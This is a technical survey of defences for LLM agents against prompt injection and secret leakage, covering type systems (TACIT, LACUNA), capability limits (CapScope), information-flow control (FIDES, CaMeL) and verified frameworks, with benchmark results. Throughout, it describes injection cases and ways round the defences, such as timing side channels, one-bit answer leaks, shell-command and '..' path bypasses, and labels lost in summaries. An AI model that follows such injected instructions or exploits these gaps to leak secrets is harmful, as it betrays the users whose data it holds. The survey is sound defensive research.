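To test secrecy, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a small software project with a folder of API keys, customer data and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, making 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user's own request was malicious. Some of the malicious requests asked for the keys directly, and others impersonated an administrator with an emergency. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

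| Model | Secrets | Secure trials | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections even without the wrapper, so those trials provide little evidence about the value of the types. Most of the evidence comes from the malicious requests. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of those 11 trials and Sonnet in 2. The guarantee rests on the type system, so the perfect scores with the wrapper mainly show that the implementation had no obvious holes and that agents could still work with the secrets, for example by anonymising employee reviews. Sonnet completed fewer tasks without the wrapper partly because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the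 user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo's four settings. Across two models and 1,926 trials, AgentDojo counted one successful attack. In that trial, a planted hotel review recommended the attacker's hotel, and the agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user. The attack counted as successful because AgentDojo searches the answer for the attacker's hotel. The type system didn't block the answer because the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

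This result probably comes more from hiding untrusted text from the main model than from pure functions. The agent is warned in its instructions that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, and is advised to put actions exactly where it wants them. This suggests that the AgentDojo version let functions inside `map` send messages or make payments, which the secrecy guarantee would forbid. This version also made agents somewhat less useful. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, they completed 53% of the office tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks, compared with 81% and 69% for CaMeL, a defence that tracks the sources of data in a restricted form of Python. The two systems were closer in banking and travel. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT did slightly better than CaMeL in banking and much better in travel, where CaMeL completed 1.4% of tasks.

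On two other benchmarks, models did about as well or slightly better when they wrote typed programs instead of ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, three models each did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with Scala in both the airline and retail settings. Odersky and colleagues credit the structured results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs. Only 0.3% to 7.9% of snippets on τ²-bench needed another attempt, depending on the model and setting, and those usually needed only one or two.

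These benchmarks do not test channels that capture checking ignores, such as running time. A pure function cannot send a key anywhere, but it can run for a long time if the key begins with "a" and stop immediately otherwise. An agent that can measure the delay learns whether the key begins with "a", and it could repeat the test for every character. TACIT also cannot check external programs. If the library lets an agent run `git`, the types record that the agent may start `git` but not what `git` will then do, so the agent still needs a sandbox. The types also do not prevent mistakes with permitted operations, such as cancelling the wrong customer's order.

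### Code written while the program runs

In TACIT, the agent writes the function passed to `map` before anyone has seen the secret. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) removes this restriction by letting a program call a model wherever it needs code. A programmer writes `agent[Int]("count the late invoices")`, and when execution reaches this call, a model writes Scala code that should produce a whole number. LACUNA compiles the code as if the programmer had typed it there, so the code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available at that point. A call inside `map` can go to a trusted local model, which can read the secret and then write code suited to it, though the compiler still requires that code to be pure.

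LACUNA runs a snippet only if all of it passes the compiler's checks. In one example, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects the snippet, so the balance stays at 100. If a Python program hit the same error while running, it would already have changed the balance.

This flexibility seems to reduce task success, unlike TACIT's simpler design. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, while the benchmark's ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par", but the gap is about 55 tasks. Typing alone probably doesn't explain it, because agents using TACIT did slightly better than their tool-calling equivalents. LACUNA also replaces the agent's usual loop with generated code, and the two experiments used different models.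 Models that are weak at programming do poorly in LACUNA. The compiler rejected 89% of the snippets that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for one telecom setting. This kept bad code from running, but the agent made little progress.

LACUNA also let more attacks through on AgentDojo, where 8 of 1,898 succeeded. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the misuse of permitted actions, which the programmer can reduce by making fewer capabilities available at each call.

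### Other ways to limit an agent's authority

*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposes Bastion, a system that would prove more about the capabilities themselves. It uses F*, a language whose types can express detailed specifications. For each agent and task, a policy supplies a small set of commands, such as reading and writing files in certain folders. The agent must write its program as a value of a type, `Cmd`, whose definition it cannot see. It can build such a value only by using the supplied commands, returning a result, or running one `Cmd` and passing its result to the next. So if the type system is sound, the agent's program can contain no other effects.

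The commands still need a correct implementation. Dijkstra monads attach a specification to each computation, so people can prove that `writefile`, for example, changes only files in the permitted folders. They would prove this once for the command, not for every program an agent writes. Bastion would also use a second AI model to remove permissions that the task does not need. The policy subtracts that model's choices from a fixed list, so a mistake by the model could make the agent less useful but could not give it access beyond that list. Omar and colleagues described planned proofs and reported no experiments.

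Agents can also get separate permissions without writing in a special language. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which checks the tool calls of coding agents while they run. In the paper's example of a repair job, one agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. A poisoned test prints an instruction to put a new signing key in an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole job has to allow edits to source files, so it would also allow this one. CapScope gives write access only to the editing agent, so the testing agent can read the instruction but cannot act on it.

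CapScope sets an upper limit on permissions before any agent reads the contents of the project. A language model proposes the limit from the user's request and a list of file names, and ordinary code then fixes it. When one agent delegates work to another, the same code removes any requested permission that exceeds the limit. Bouras and colleagues tested the system on five small Python repairs with injections in five places, using one model, Qwen3.5 Flash. Each arrangement had 75 runs:

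| Permissions | Successful attacks | Completed repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for every agent | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like normal development work. CapScope's advantage over the task policy comes mostly from denying an agent permissions that another agent on the same job needs. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs. Repeated attempts after a refusal account for some of the extra time. In two of the failed repairs, the initial limit omitted a permission the job required. All three successful attacks came through a project instruction file that the coordinating agent reads. Bouras and colleagues trace such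 attacks to permissions that were too broad for the subtask, or to injected text that influenced which permissions the coordinating agent passed on.

CapScope provides much weaker guarantees about secrets than TACIT. It checks file names and commands as text, so it is not an object-capability system. An agent may copy a secret from a file it can read to a file it can write, and search commands such as `grep` can read files outside the agent's permitted folders. A permitted test command runs project code, which an attacker may have modified, and CapScope does not inspect what that code does.

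## Tracking where an agent's data came from

CapScope allows secrets to be copied, but information-flow control can prevent this because it attaches the restriction to the data. Software gives every piece of data a label, updates the labels as data moves and combines, and checks them against a policy before each tool call. TACIT's wrapper for secrets is a simple case with a single label. The general case is hard for agents because most of their data passes through a language model, and nobody can tell which parts of the model's input affected its output.

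### Labels and joins

A secrecy label records who may learn a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether someone untrustworthy could have influenced it. The simplest secrecy labels are public and secret, and the simplest integrity labels are trusted and untrusted. The notation a ⊑ b means that data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. So public ⊑ secret, because a secret folder may hold public data, and trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may go wherever untrusted data is acceptable. The reverse flows break the policy.

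When a program combines data labeled a with data labeled b, the result gets the join of the two labels, written a ⊔ b. The join is the least restrictive label that both a and b may flow to, so public ⊔ secret is secret, and trusted ⊔ untrusted is untrusted. Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels this way in 1976.

Labels can carry more detail. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let a secrecy label list the people who may read the data. A shorter list is more restrictive, so R ⊑ S when everyone in S is also in R, and the join keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list. A document that draws on both gets the label

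{Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Ana must not see the result because it could reveal the prices, and Dev must not because it could reveal the contract. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written part of the data. The join of two such labels is their union, since anyone who influenced either source may have influenced the result.

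### What a model's output inherits

In conventional code, an analysis can often show that a result does not depend on a particular input. But a language model computes its output from all the text in its context, so an injected sentence anywhere in that text may have changed the output. The safe rule, which requires no knowledge of the model's weights, is to label the output with the join of the labels of everything the model read.

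This rule soon blocks useful work. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the morning's mail and reply to a colleague. Anyone can send mail, so the text is untrusted. While that text is in the context, the agent framework labels every output untrusted, including the call that sends the reply the user wanted. If the policy requires a trusted decision before mail goes out, the framework has to block the call, whether or not the mail contained an attack.

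Some researchers have tried to relax the rule. They find a few messages that lead the model to a similar answer, rerun it on those alone, and give the answer only those messages' labels. Costa and colleagues keep the strict rule and instead try to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system built at Microsoft, runs the usual agent loop with labels on every message, tool call, argument and result. Before each tool call, conventional code applies two kinds of rule. A call with consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted label, which means that no untrusted text can have influenced the decision to make it. A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

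FIDES keeps the main model's context trusted by hiding tool results that have a more restrictive label than the context. It stores each of these results in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the framework fills in the contents when it runs the call. Results that would not change the context's label stay visible. For example, the context might contain an email's date, which the mail server supplied, and a variable name in place of the body.

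Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. For these, FIDES uses the dual-model design, which Simon Willison described in 2023. A second, quarantined model with no tools reads the hidden text, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable with the joined label. An injection can corrupt the answer but cannot make the quarantined model call a tool.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the top three emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

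1. The main model calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the emails in `#read_emails_0`.
2. The main model has the quarantined model summarise that variable, and FIDES stores the summary in `#query_llm_0`.
3. The main model calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name as the recipient and `#query_llm_0` as the message.

The main model decided to send the message and chose the recipient without reading the emails, so both choices are trusted. The message text is untrusted, but a policy can allow untrusted data in that one argument. An injection can make the summary empty or false, but it cannot change who receives it. The rule about readers may still block the message if the colleague never received the original emails. A developer can drop that rule when the decision to send is trusted, on the assumption that the user meant to share the contents.

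The main model sometimes needs information from the hidden text to choose its next step. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if one of the emails requests a meeting. FIDES has the quarantined model check the emails for such a request and restricts its output to yes or no. The main model reads this answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool.

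The main model's context now contains untrusted data, but only one bit of it. FIDES includes the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, but it lets an attacker decide whether the event appears, and the attacker also controls the event's details. FIDES can also let the quarantined model choose from a list of actions. If "forward the email" is on that list, an attacker can select it. Many yes-or-no answers can add up to a long message, so a developer has to limit the number of questions as well as the options.

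### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks each system completed when nobody attacked it.

| System | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | No | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loop | Yes | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
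| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even on the ordinary loop. Hiding results lets the agent do more under those checks. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary loop completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks most payments after the agent has read one. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variables or making unnecessary calls. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

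The zero means that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own checker counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected the runs and discounted them because the policy had blocked the harmful call, the policy permitted the action, or the injection only changed the agent's text. They had also based the labels on the test's own attacks, marking a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. In a real deployment, someone has to decide which fields an attacker can write to without having seen the attacks. The tested version also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so the experiment did not measure how much useful work they allow or how much risk they add.

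Later measurements suggest that AgentDojo is now more useful for measuring how much flow control reduces task completion than how well it prevents attacks. *APPA* (2026) omitted the benchmark because frontier models resisted its standard attacks without any defence. *SPA* (2026), which tests a different information-flow system, found that at most 0.4% of the attacks succeeded in any configuration. Turning on flow control eliminated the last four successful attacks, leaving none in 949 runs, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The flow check stopped about 53% of trials, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

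Flow control can block more attacks where attacks still succeed without it. In control runs on AgentThreatBench with open settings, APPA and FIDES completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. None of 720 attacks succeeded against APPA's own system, but it completed fewer tasks, 64.2% to 76.7%.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The usual standard in information-flow research is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. A program meets it if any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to an observer who sees only public data.

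An agent that satisfies this can do very little. If an assistant answers meeting requests with the user's free times, a different calendar produces a different reply, so the assistant fails. Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean banning every publicly visible call after any call that may read a secret. FIDES instead enforces explicit secrecy, which considers one sequence of steps at a time. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two versions of the stored data agree on everything public, and write g for the change that a sequence of steps makes to the data. An agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, whenever it takes such a sequence starting from d₁,

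d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂.

A step that copies a salary into an outgoing message violates explicit secrecy, because the message differs for each salary. But suppose an agent sends "1" if the salary is above some threshold and "0" otherwise. One sequence of steps always writes "1" and the other always writes "0", so both satisfy explicit secrecy, even though the choice between them reveals whether the salary is above the threshold. Enough of these choices could reveal the exact salary. Explicit secrecy also ignores timing.

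*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises FIDES for treating any path from a data source to a tool call as evidence that the data spread, and for not tracking how data affects decisions inside the model's reasoning. Assuming influence wherever a path exists is the right choice for blocking calls, but a poor way to establish afterwards whether the data affected the call.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

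Noninterference forbids the calendar reply that the user wanted, and explicit secrecy can miss a leak that an injection caused. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) distinguishes the wanted reply from the leak by comparing the agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The two agents are otherwise identical. They run the same plan, which a trusted planner wrote from the user's request before any untrusted content arrived, under the same monitor, the software that allows or denies each call.

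Two runs of an agent leak a pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if they contain those secrets, the attacker supplied the same content to both, and the attacker observed different results. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs, can also leak every pair that the agent leaks. The attacker may send the reference agent different content from what it sent the agent.

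For example, Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" without requesting one, and the assistant obeys. The reference agent would ignore that email, but it would send the same calendar in answer to a genuine request. The attacker has learned nothing they could not have got by requesting a meeting, so the assistant is secure against this injection relative to the reference agent. If the assistant also has a password reset code in its memory and obeys an email telling it to include the code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code. The plan determines what the assistant may disclose, so nobody has to write a policy listing it.

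Dongol illustrates a weakness in this definition with an agent that tells the attacker whether a guess matches a secret, revealing one bit per guess. If an injection makes the agent send the whole secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets some guess would tell them apart. A stricter version, uniform relative security, fixes this by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen independently of the secrets.

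### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor rule that removes certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Suppose an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. If the web tool is one of those the fence removes, the monitor denies the call and no request reaches the attacker.

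Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, under these conditions:

- The fence covers every tool that an injection can call, takes effect at the first untrusted read, and stays in place for the rest of the run.
- Each successful injection produces a single tool call, not a program that can also change the agent's variables.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, although it may compute the arguments of its calls from secrets.
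- The attacker sees the content and order of the permitted calls, but not their timing or the refusals.
- Trusted software runs the plan, and every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and nothing visible changes, so the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same in both runs. This also proves the stricter, uniform version. For agents that run forever, the proof also requires that the model cannot keep following injected instructions forever without returning to the plan. A long-running agent can get its tools back only by starting a new session with an empty context.

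The theorem assumes nothing about the weights beyond these conditions, but the conditions are restrictive. A real model has secrets and refusals in its context and could decide when to make calls based on them. The fence would deny those calls too, so the condition about the schedule may be unnecessary, but Dongol leaves that case to future work. The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses each call after seeing the last result, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. If the fence removes the tool for replying to email, the agent also cannot reply to the email it has just read. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tool.

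Dongol also judged 25 small example agents. Ten are relatively secure, nine leak, and the result for the other six depends on a stated condition. Most of the positive verdicts cover only the attacks modelled for that agent. Several of the cases concern common defences:

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Remove the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure |
| Remove it after that read but before reading a secret | Leaks what was already in memory |
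| The user approves the next use of a tool | Leaks |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure if the attacker cannot see timing |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before the untrusted read | Secure against injected messages |
| Allow one message, still unsent at the untrusted read | Leaks |
| Mark untrusted text so that the model will ignore instructions in it | Leaks unless the model respects the marks |

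Approving a tool fails because the injected call can use up the approval before the planned call does. The protection from marking the text depends on the model's training. The theorem assumes the attacker can choose how the model interprets text, which includes choosing an interpretation that ignores the marks.

Isabelle checked all of the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines. Claude models helped write them. The proofs are about a mathematical description of agents and monitors, so the guarantee applies to a real system only if its software matches that description.

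### Flow tracking across several agents

CaMeL combines the dual-model design with a plan fixed in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main model writes a Python program from the user's request before it sees any data. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks policies before tool calls. Untrusted data can affect which branch the program takes but cannot add new branches.

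A program's branches can still leak private data. In one of Dongol's examples, a program with CaMeL-style labels sends the attacker "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both values are public, so every call passes the check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL has a strict mode, which Dongol did not analyse, that is meant to prevent this leak by also labelling values with the conditions that control them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies. For example, a variable may keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined whether the program changed it. They propose a form of noninterference for models whose outputs are random. Changing the secret or untrusted inputs must not change the probabilities of what the observer sees, apart from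 whether the run finishes.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent directs a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, but the database contains an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The instruction does not change the coordinating agent's or the database agent's program, because their main models never receive the database contents. But the coordinating agent's program inserts the summary, which carries the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its main model reads the instruction and writes a program that also sends the email.

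Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can put tool results into their requests to one another, then in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, some user request lets untrusted data shape an agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. One part is a message that the receiving agent's main model reads, and it must not depend on any tool output. The other contains tool outputs as variables that keep their labels, and the main model sees only the variables' names. *MAS-Guard* (2026) adapts FIDES similarly, storing other agents' outputs in memory and giving the planner only references to them.

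Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. Without any defence, the success rate ranged from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to zero against GPT-5.5, and was 1.5% against Claude Fable 5.

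On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. Most failures occurred because the program had to be fixed before any data was available. For example, an agent that could not find the requested dates might return data for nearby ones, and the program would continue without detecting the mismatch.

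### Labels on single arguments

Like IntentCap, the system in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) checks the source and role of each argument in a tool call. For example, a web page may supply the body of an email but not the recipient.

Untrusted data can influence an agent's tool call even when the text of the call comes from a trusted source. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, considers an agent that reads the log of a failed software test. The name of the tool it calls next may come from a trusted list, but if text in the log led the model to choose that tool, the choice is untrusted. Santos-Grueiro's system therefore tracks influence on each protected argument and on the decision to make the call. Trusted code can release a value from the log for one purpose only. For example, it may check that a file path in the log belongs to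 the project and then allow it as the file to edit, but not as part of a command. The system let through no unauthorised calls in 720 AgentDojo episodes or in 400 episodes with a coding agent, though the coding agent safely completed only 231 of its tasks. This result depends on complete records of influence, and the system rejects a call if it does not know what influenced a protected argument.

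Those records are hard to keep. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PACE* that ordinary tracking needs every step to pass labels on, but agents send data through models and tools that do not. PACE tries to restore lost labels by searching each argument for protected values, including copies in several standard encodings. This search misses paraphrases, translations and secrets split into pieces. Li and colleagues prove guarantees for a strict version of PACE, but all their experiments used a practical version that can restore calls the flow check had blocked. The low attack rates they report are therefore evidence only about the practical version.

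### Labels lost in a summary

Long sessions create another gap because, when a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent framework has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. The summary draws on the user's messages, tool results and any injected text, so under the join rule it is untrusted. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the framework inserted the summary as a user message, which in effect relabelled it as trusted.

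This undermines defences that derive permissions from the user's words, such as Progent. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and when Progent derives its next policy from the summary, that policy permits the payment. Progent originally keeps its first policy, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request because this raised the share of later tasks that agents completed from 12% to 68%.

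When frontier models write summaries, they often mark injected instructions as suspicious but rarely mark false data. In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice stated a different one as fact. Policies based on the user's own words never accepted the attacker's account, while policies based on the summary accepted it 91% of the time with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

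Better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts an account from a genuine notice, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged notice. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that sees only text and not who wrote it,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the forged notice looks exactly like a genuine one, the distance is zero, and the system must accept both equally often, whatever model it uses.

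The solution keeps a record of who wrote what. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each of the user's messages when it arrives. Once a summary is made, the agent reads it, but the policy writer receives all the tagged messages in order, or nothing if any check fails. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, and the design withstood eight attacks built to defeat it. An attacker who can tamper with the stored records can still make the software refuse every action. The tags also do not help if the user says to pay whatever account is listed on an invoice, because the software then has to authenticate the invoice's source.

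## Proving the software around an agent

Most of the defences described so far rely on conventional software to apply a rule every time it should. If a bug skips the check on one path through the agent framework, tests may never exercise that path, and an attacker can use it no matter how good the policy is. Moon and Varshney propose containment verification, a machine-checked proof that the framework emits only permitted effects.

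### A model that may return anything

A proof about the framework needs some assumption about what the model will return. Moon and Varshney assume only that it returns a value of type `Action`, which lists the kinds of action the framework accepts. In their Dafny code, the call to the model is a method without a body, so Dafny has to prove the framework safe for every value of that type, and the proof covers every possible sequence of actions. This stand-in for the model is called a havoc oracle, after a command in verification languages that gives a variable an arbitrary value.

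The policy applies to one step at a time. Let s be the framework's state before the step, a the action the model returned, e the event the framework emits, and s′ the state afterwards. The policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true exactly when the step is permitted. A refusal is also a step, with an event that has no outside effect. Because Π includes e, a framework that carried out a forbidden effect would violate the policy even if it left the effect out of the log.

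### One refused read

Suppose a developer restricts an agent to the folder `/project`, and hidden text in a document tells it to read `/home/ana/login.key`.

1. The model produces text that names the file-reading tool and this path.
2. A parser turns the text into the action a = Read("/home/ana/login.key").
3. The verified code compares the path with the workspace folder recorded in s. The path is outside, so the code emits a no-effect event and opens no file.
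4. The list of files read is the same in s′ as in s.

Π requires that if e is a read, its path lies inside the workspace folder. Here e is not a read, so the step satisfies the policy. The proof establishes this for every path and every state the framework can reach, however many permitted files the agent has already read or forbidden ones it has tried to read.

The proof does not cover the parser. If the parser misreads a request, the framework may open the wrong file, but only one inside the workspace folder, because the check runs after parsing. The definition of "inside" is a more serious concern. The published lemma requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If this is a comparison of text, the path `/project/../home/ana/login.key` passes, even though the `..` leads back out of the folder. Other code must then resolve each path to its true location before the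 check, and that code is part of the trusted base.

### The soundness theorem

Real framework code has many details that have nothing to do with safety. Moon and Varshney therefore prove the policy for a simple abstract machine M and then show that the implementation I refines it. Write i →(a, e) i′ if I, given action a in state i, can emit event e and move to state i′, and use the same notation for M. The proof defines which states and events of the two machines correspond, and establishes three conditions:

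- **Start:** the initial states of M and I correspond.
- **Step:** if m corresponds to i, and i →(a, e) i′, then M has a step m →(a, d) m′ with the same action, where d corresponds to e and m′ corresponds to i′.
- **Policy:** for every such pair of steps, Π_M(m, a, d, m′) ⇒ Π_I(i, a, e, i′).

The theorem also assumes that both machines can always take a step, whatever the action. Under these assumptions, if M satisfies Π_M at every step for every sequence of actions, and I refines M in this sense, then I satisfies Π_I at every step for every sequence of actions.

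To prove it, we start with any run of I and build a run of M from the same actions, one step at a time. The start and step conditions ensure this is always possible. M's run satisfies its policy, and the policy condition implies the same for the run of I. The proof does not depend on how the model chose its actions.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of steps. Their version has four kinds of action. Its policy allows the framework to read files only in the workspace folder, call only listed tools, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

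Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. One test workflow reads files, and the other retrieves documents to answer questions. Each went through the process twice, once with the framework's code hidden from the model while it wrote the safety property and once with the code visible. Dafny proved everything required in all four runs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. A run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is little enough computation that a developer could repeat the proof whenever the framework changes.

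Dafny then compiles the verified program to Python, so the guarantee applies to this generated code and not to the PocketFlow package that developers download. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, which nobody has proved correct. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the generated code recorded only permitted events. The larger uncertainty is whether the approach will work on widely used frameworks, which have far more kinds of action and more complicated code for handling them.

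One of the four specifications was true only because the list it checked was empty. The document-retrieval workflow records the documents it opens in `docs_read` and should open only those on an approved list. The template for the safety property had no field for documents, but it had a list called `tool_calls` and required every entry to be an approved tool. With the code hidden, the model used `tool_calls` to represent the opened documents, so the rule restricted them. With the code visible, the model treated documents and tools as different things and left `tool_calls` empty. Dafny accepted the rule because an empty list has no unapproved entries, but the rule did not limit which documents the workflow could open.

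Verification engineers know this kind of failure well, and the process included checks meant to catch it. These checks damaged the proof in various ways and confirmed that Dafny then rejected it. But they tested only the part of the proof about how the workflow moves between steps, not whether each safety rule ever applied to anything. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each list in a rule can gain an entry.

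### Effects outside the interface

The theorem is about modelled events, so applying it to a running agent requires effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface as one of those events. If the surrounding Python program includes a library that bypasses that interface when it opens files, the agent may be able to read the login key through the library without contradicting the theorem.

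A general shell command causes the same problem inside the interface. Suppose the list of approved tools includes `run_shell`, and the model calls it with a command that prints the key. The framework emits a tool-call event for an approved tool, which the policy permits. The rule about files doesn't apply, because the framework itself reads no file. A stricter policy could inspect the command, but by Rice's theorem no inspection can decide exactly what an arbitrary script will do. The proof remains valid but guarantees almost nothing about the agent's effects, so the sandbox has to provide the protection. Many coding agents depend on a shell, so developers would have to give them narrower tools to get much benefit from containment verification.

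### Programs that arrive with proofs

Containment verification relies on the framework to check each action as it comes. An agent could instead submit a whole program with evidence that it is safe. George Necula described this idea in 1997 as proof-carrying code, for computers that have to run code from sources they don't trust. The host publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host uses the program and the policy to compute a formula that is true only if the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. If someone alters the program in transit, the host computes the formula for the altered version, so that version passes the check only if it is safe too.

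Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking one is mechanical and usually fast. The host has to trust its policy, the code that computes the formula, and the proof checker, but not the producer, so the producer could be a language model that an attacker controls.

*Guardians of the Agents* (Erik Meijer, 2025) proposes a similar procedure for agents. The model writes a complete plan as a small structured program, and software verifies the plan before any tool runs. For example, a user asks for a summary of their email, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the mail tool's description to send every summary to an outside address. The model adds this step to its plan. The policy forbids including data from the mail-reading tool in the body of a message to anyone outside the company. A program analyser finds that the plan would do this and rejects the plan before the agent fetches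 any mail.

The article says the agent must supply proofs, but in this example a standard analyser checks the plan without one. In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer (2026) has the model return both a plan and a Lean proof, and credits the idea to proof-carrying code. A supplied proof allows richer policies, because an automatic analyser must reject any safe plan it cannot prove safe on its own.

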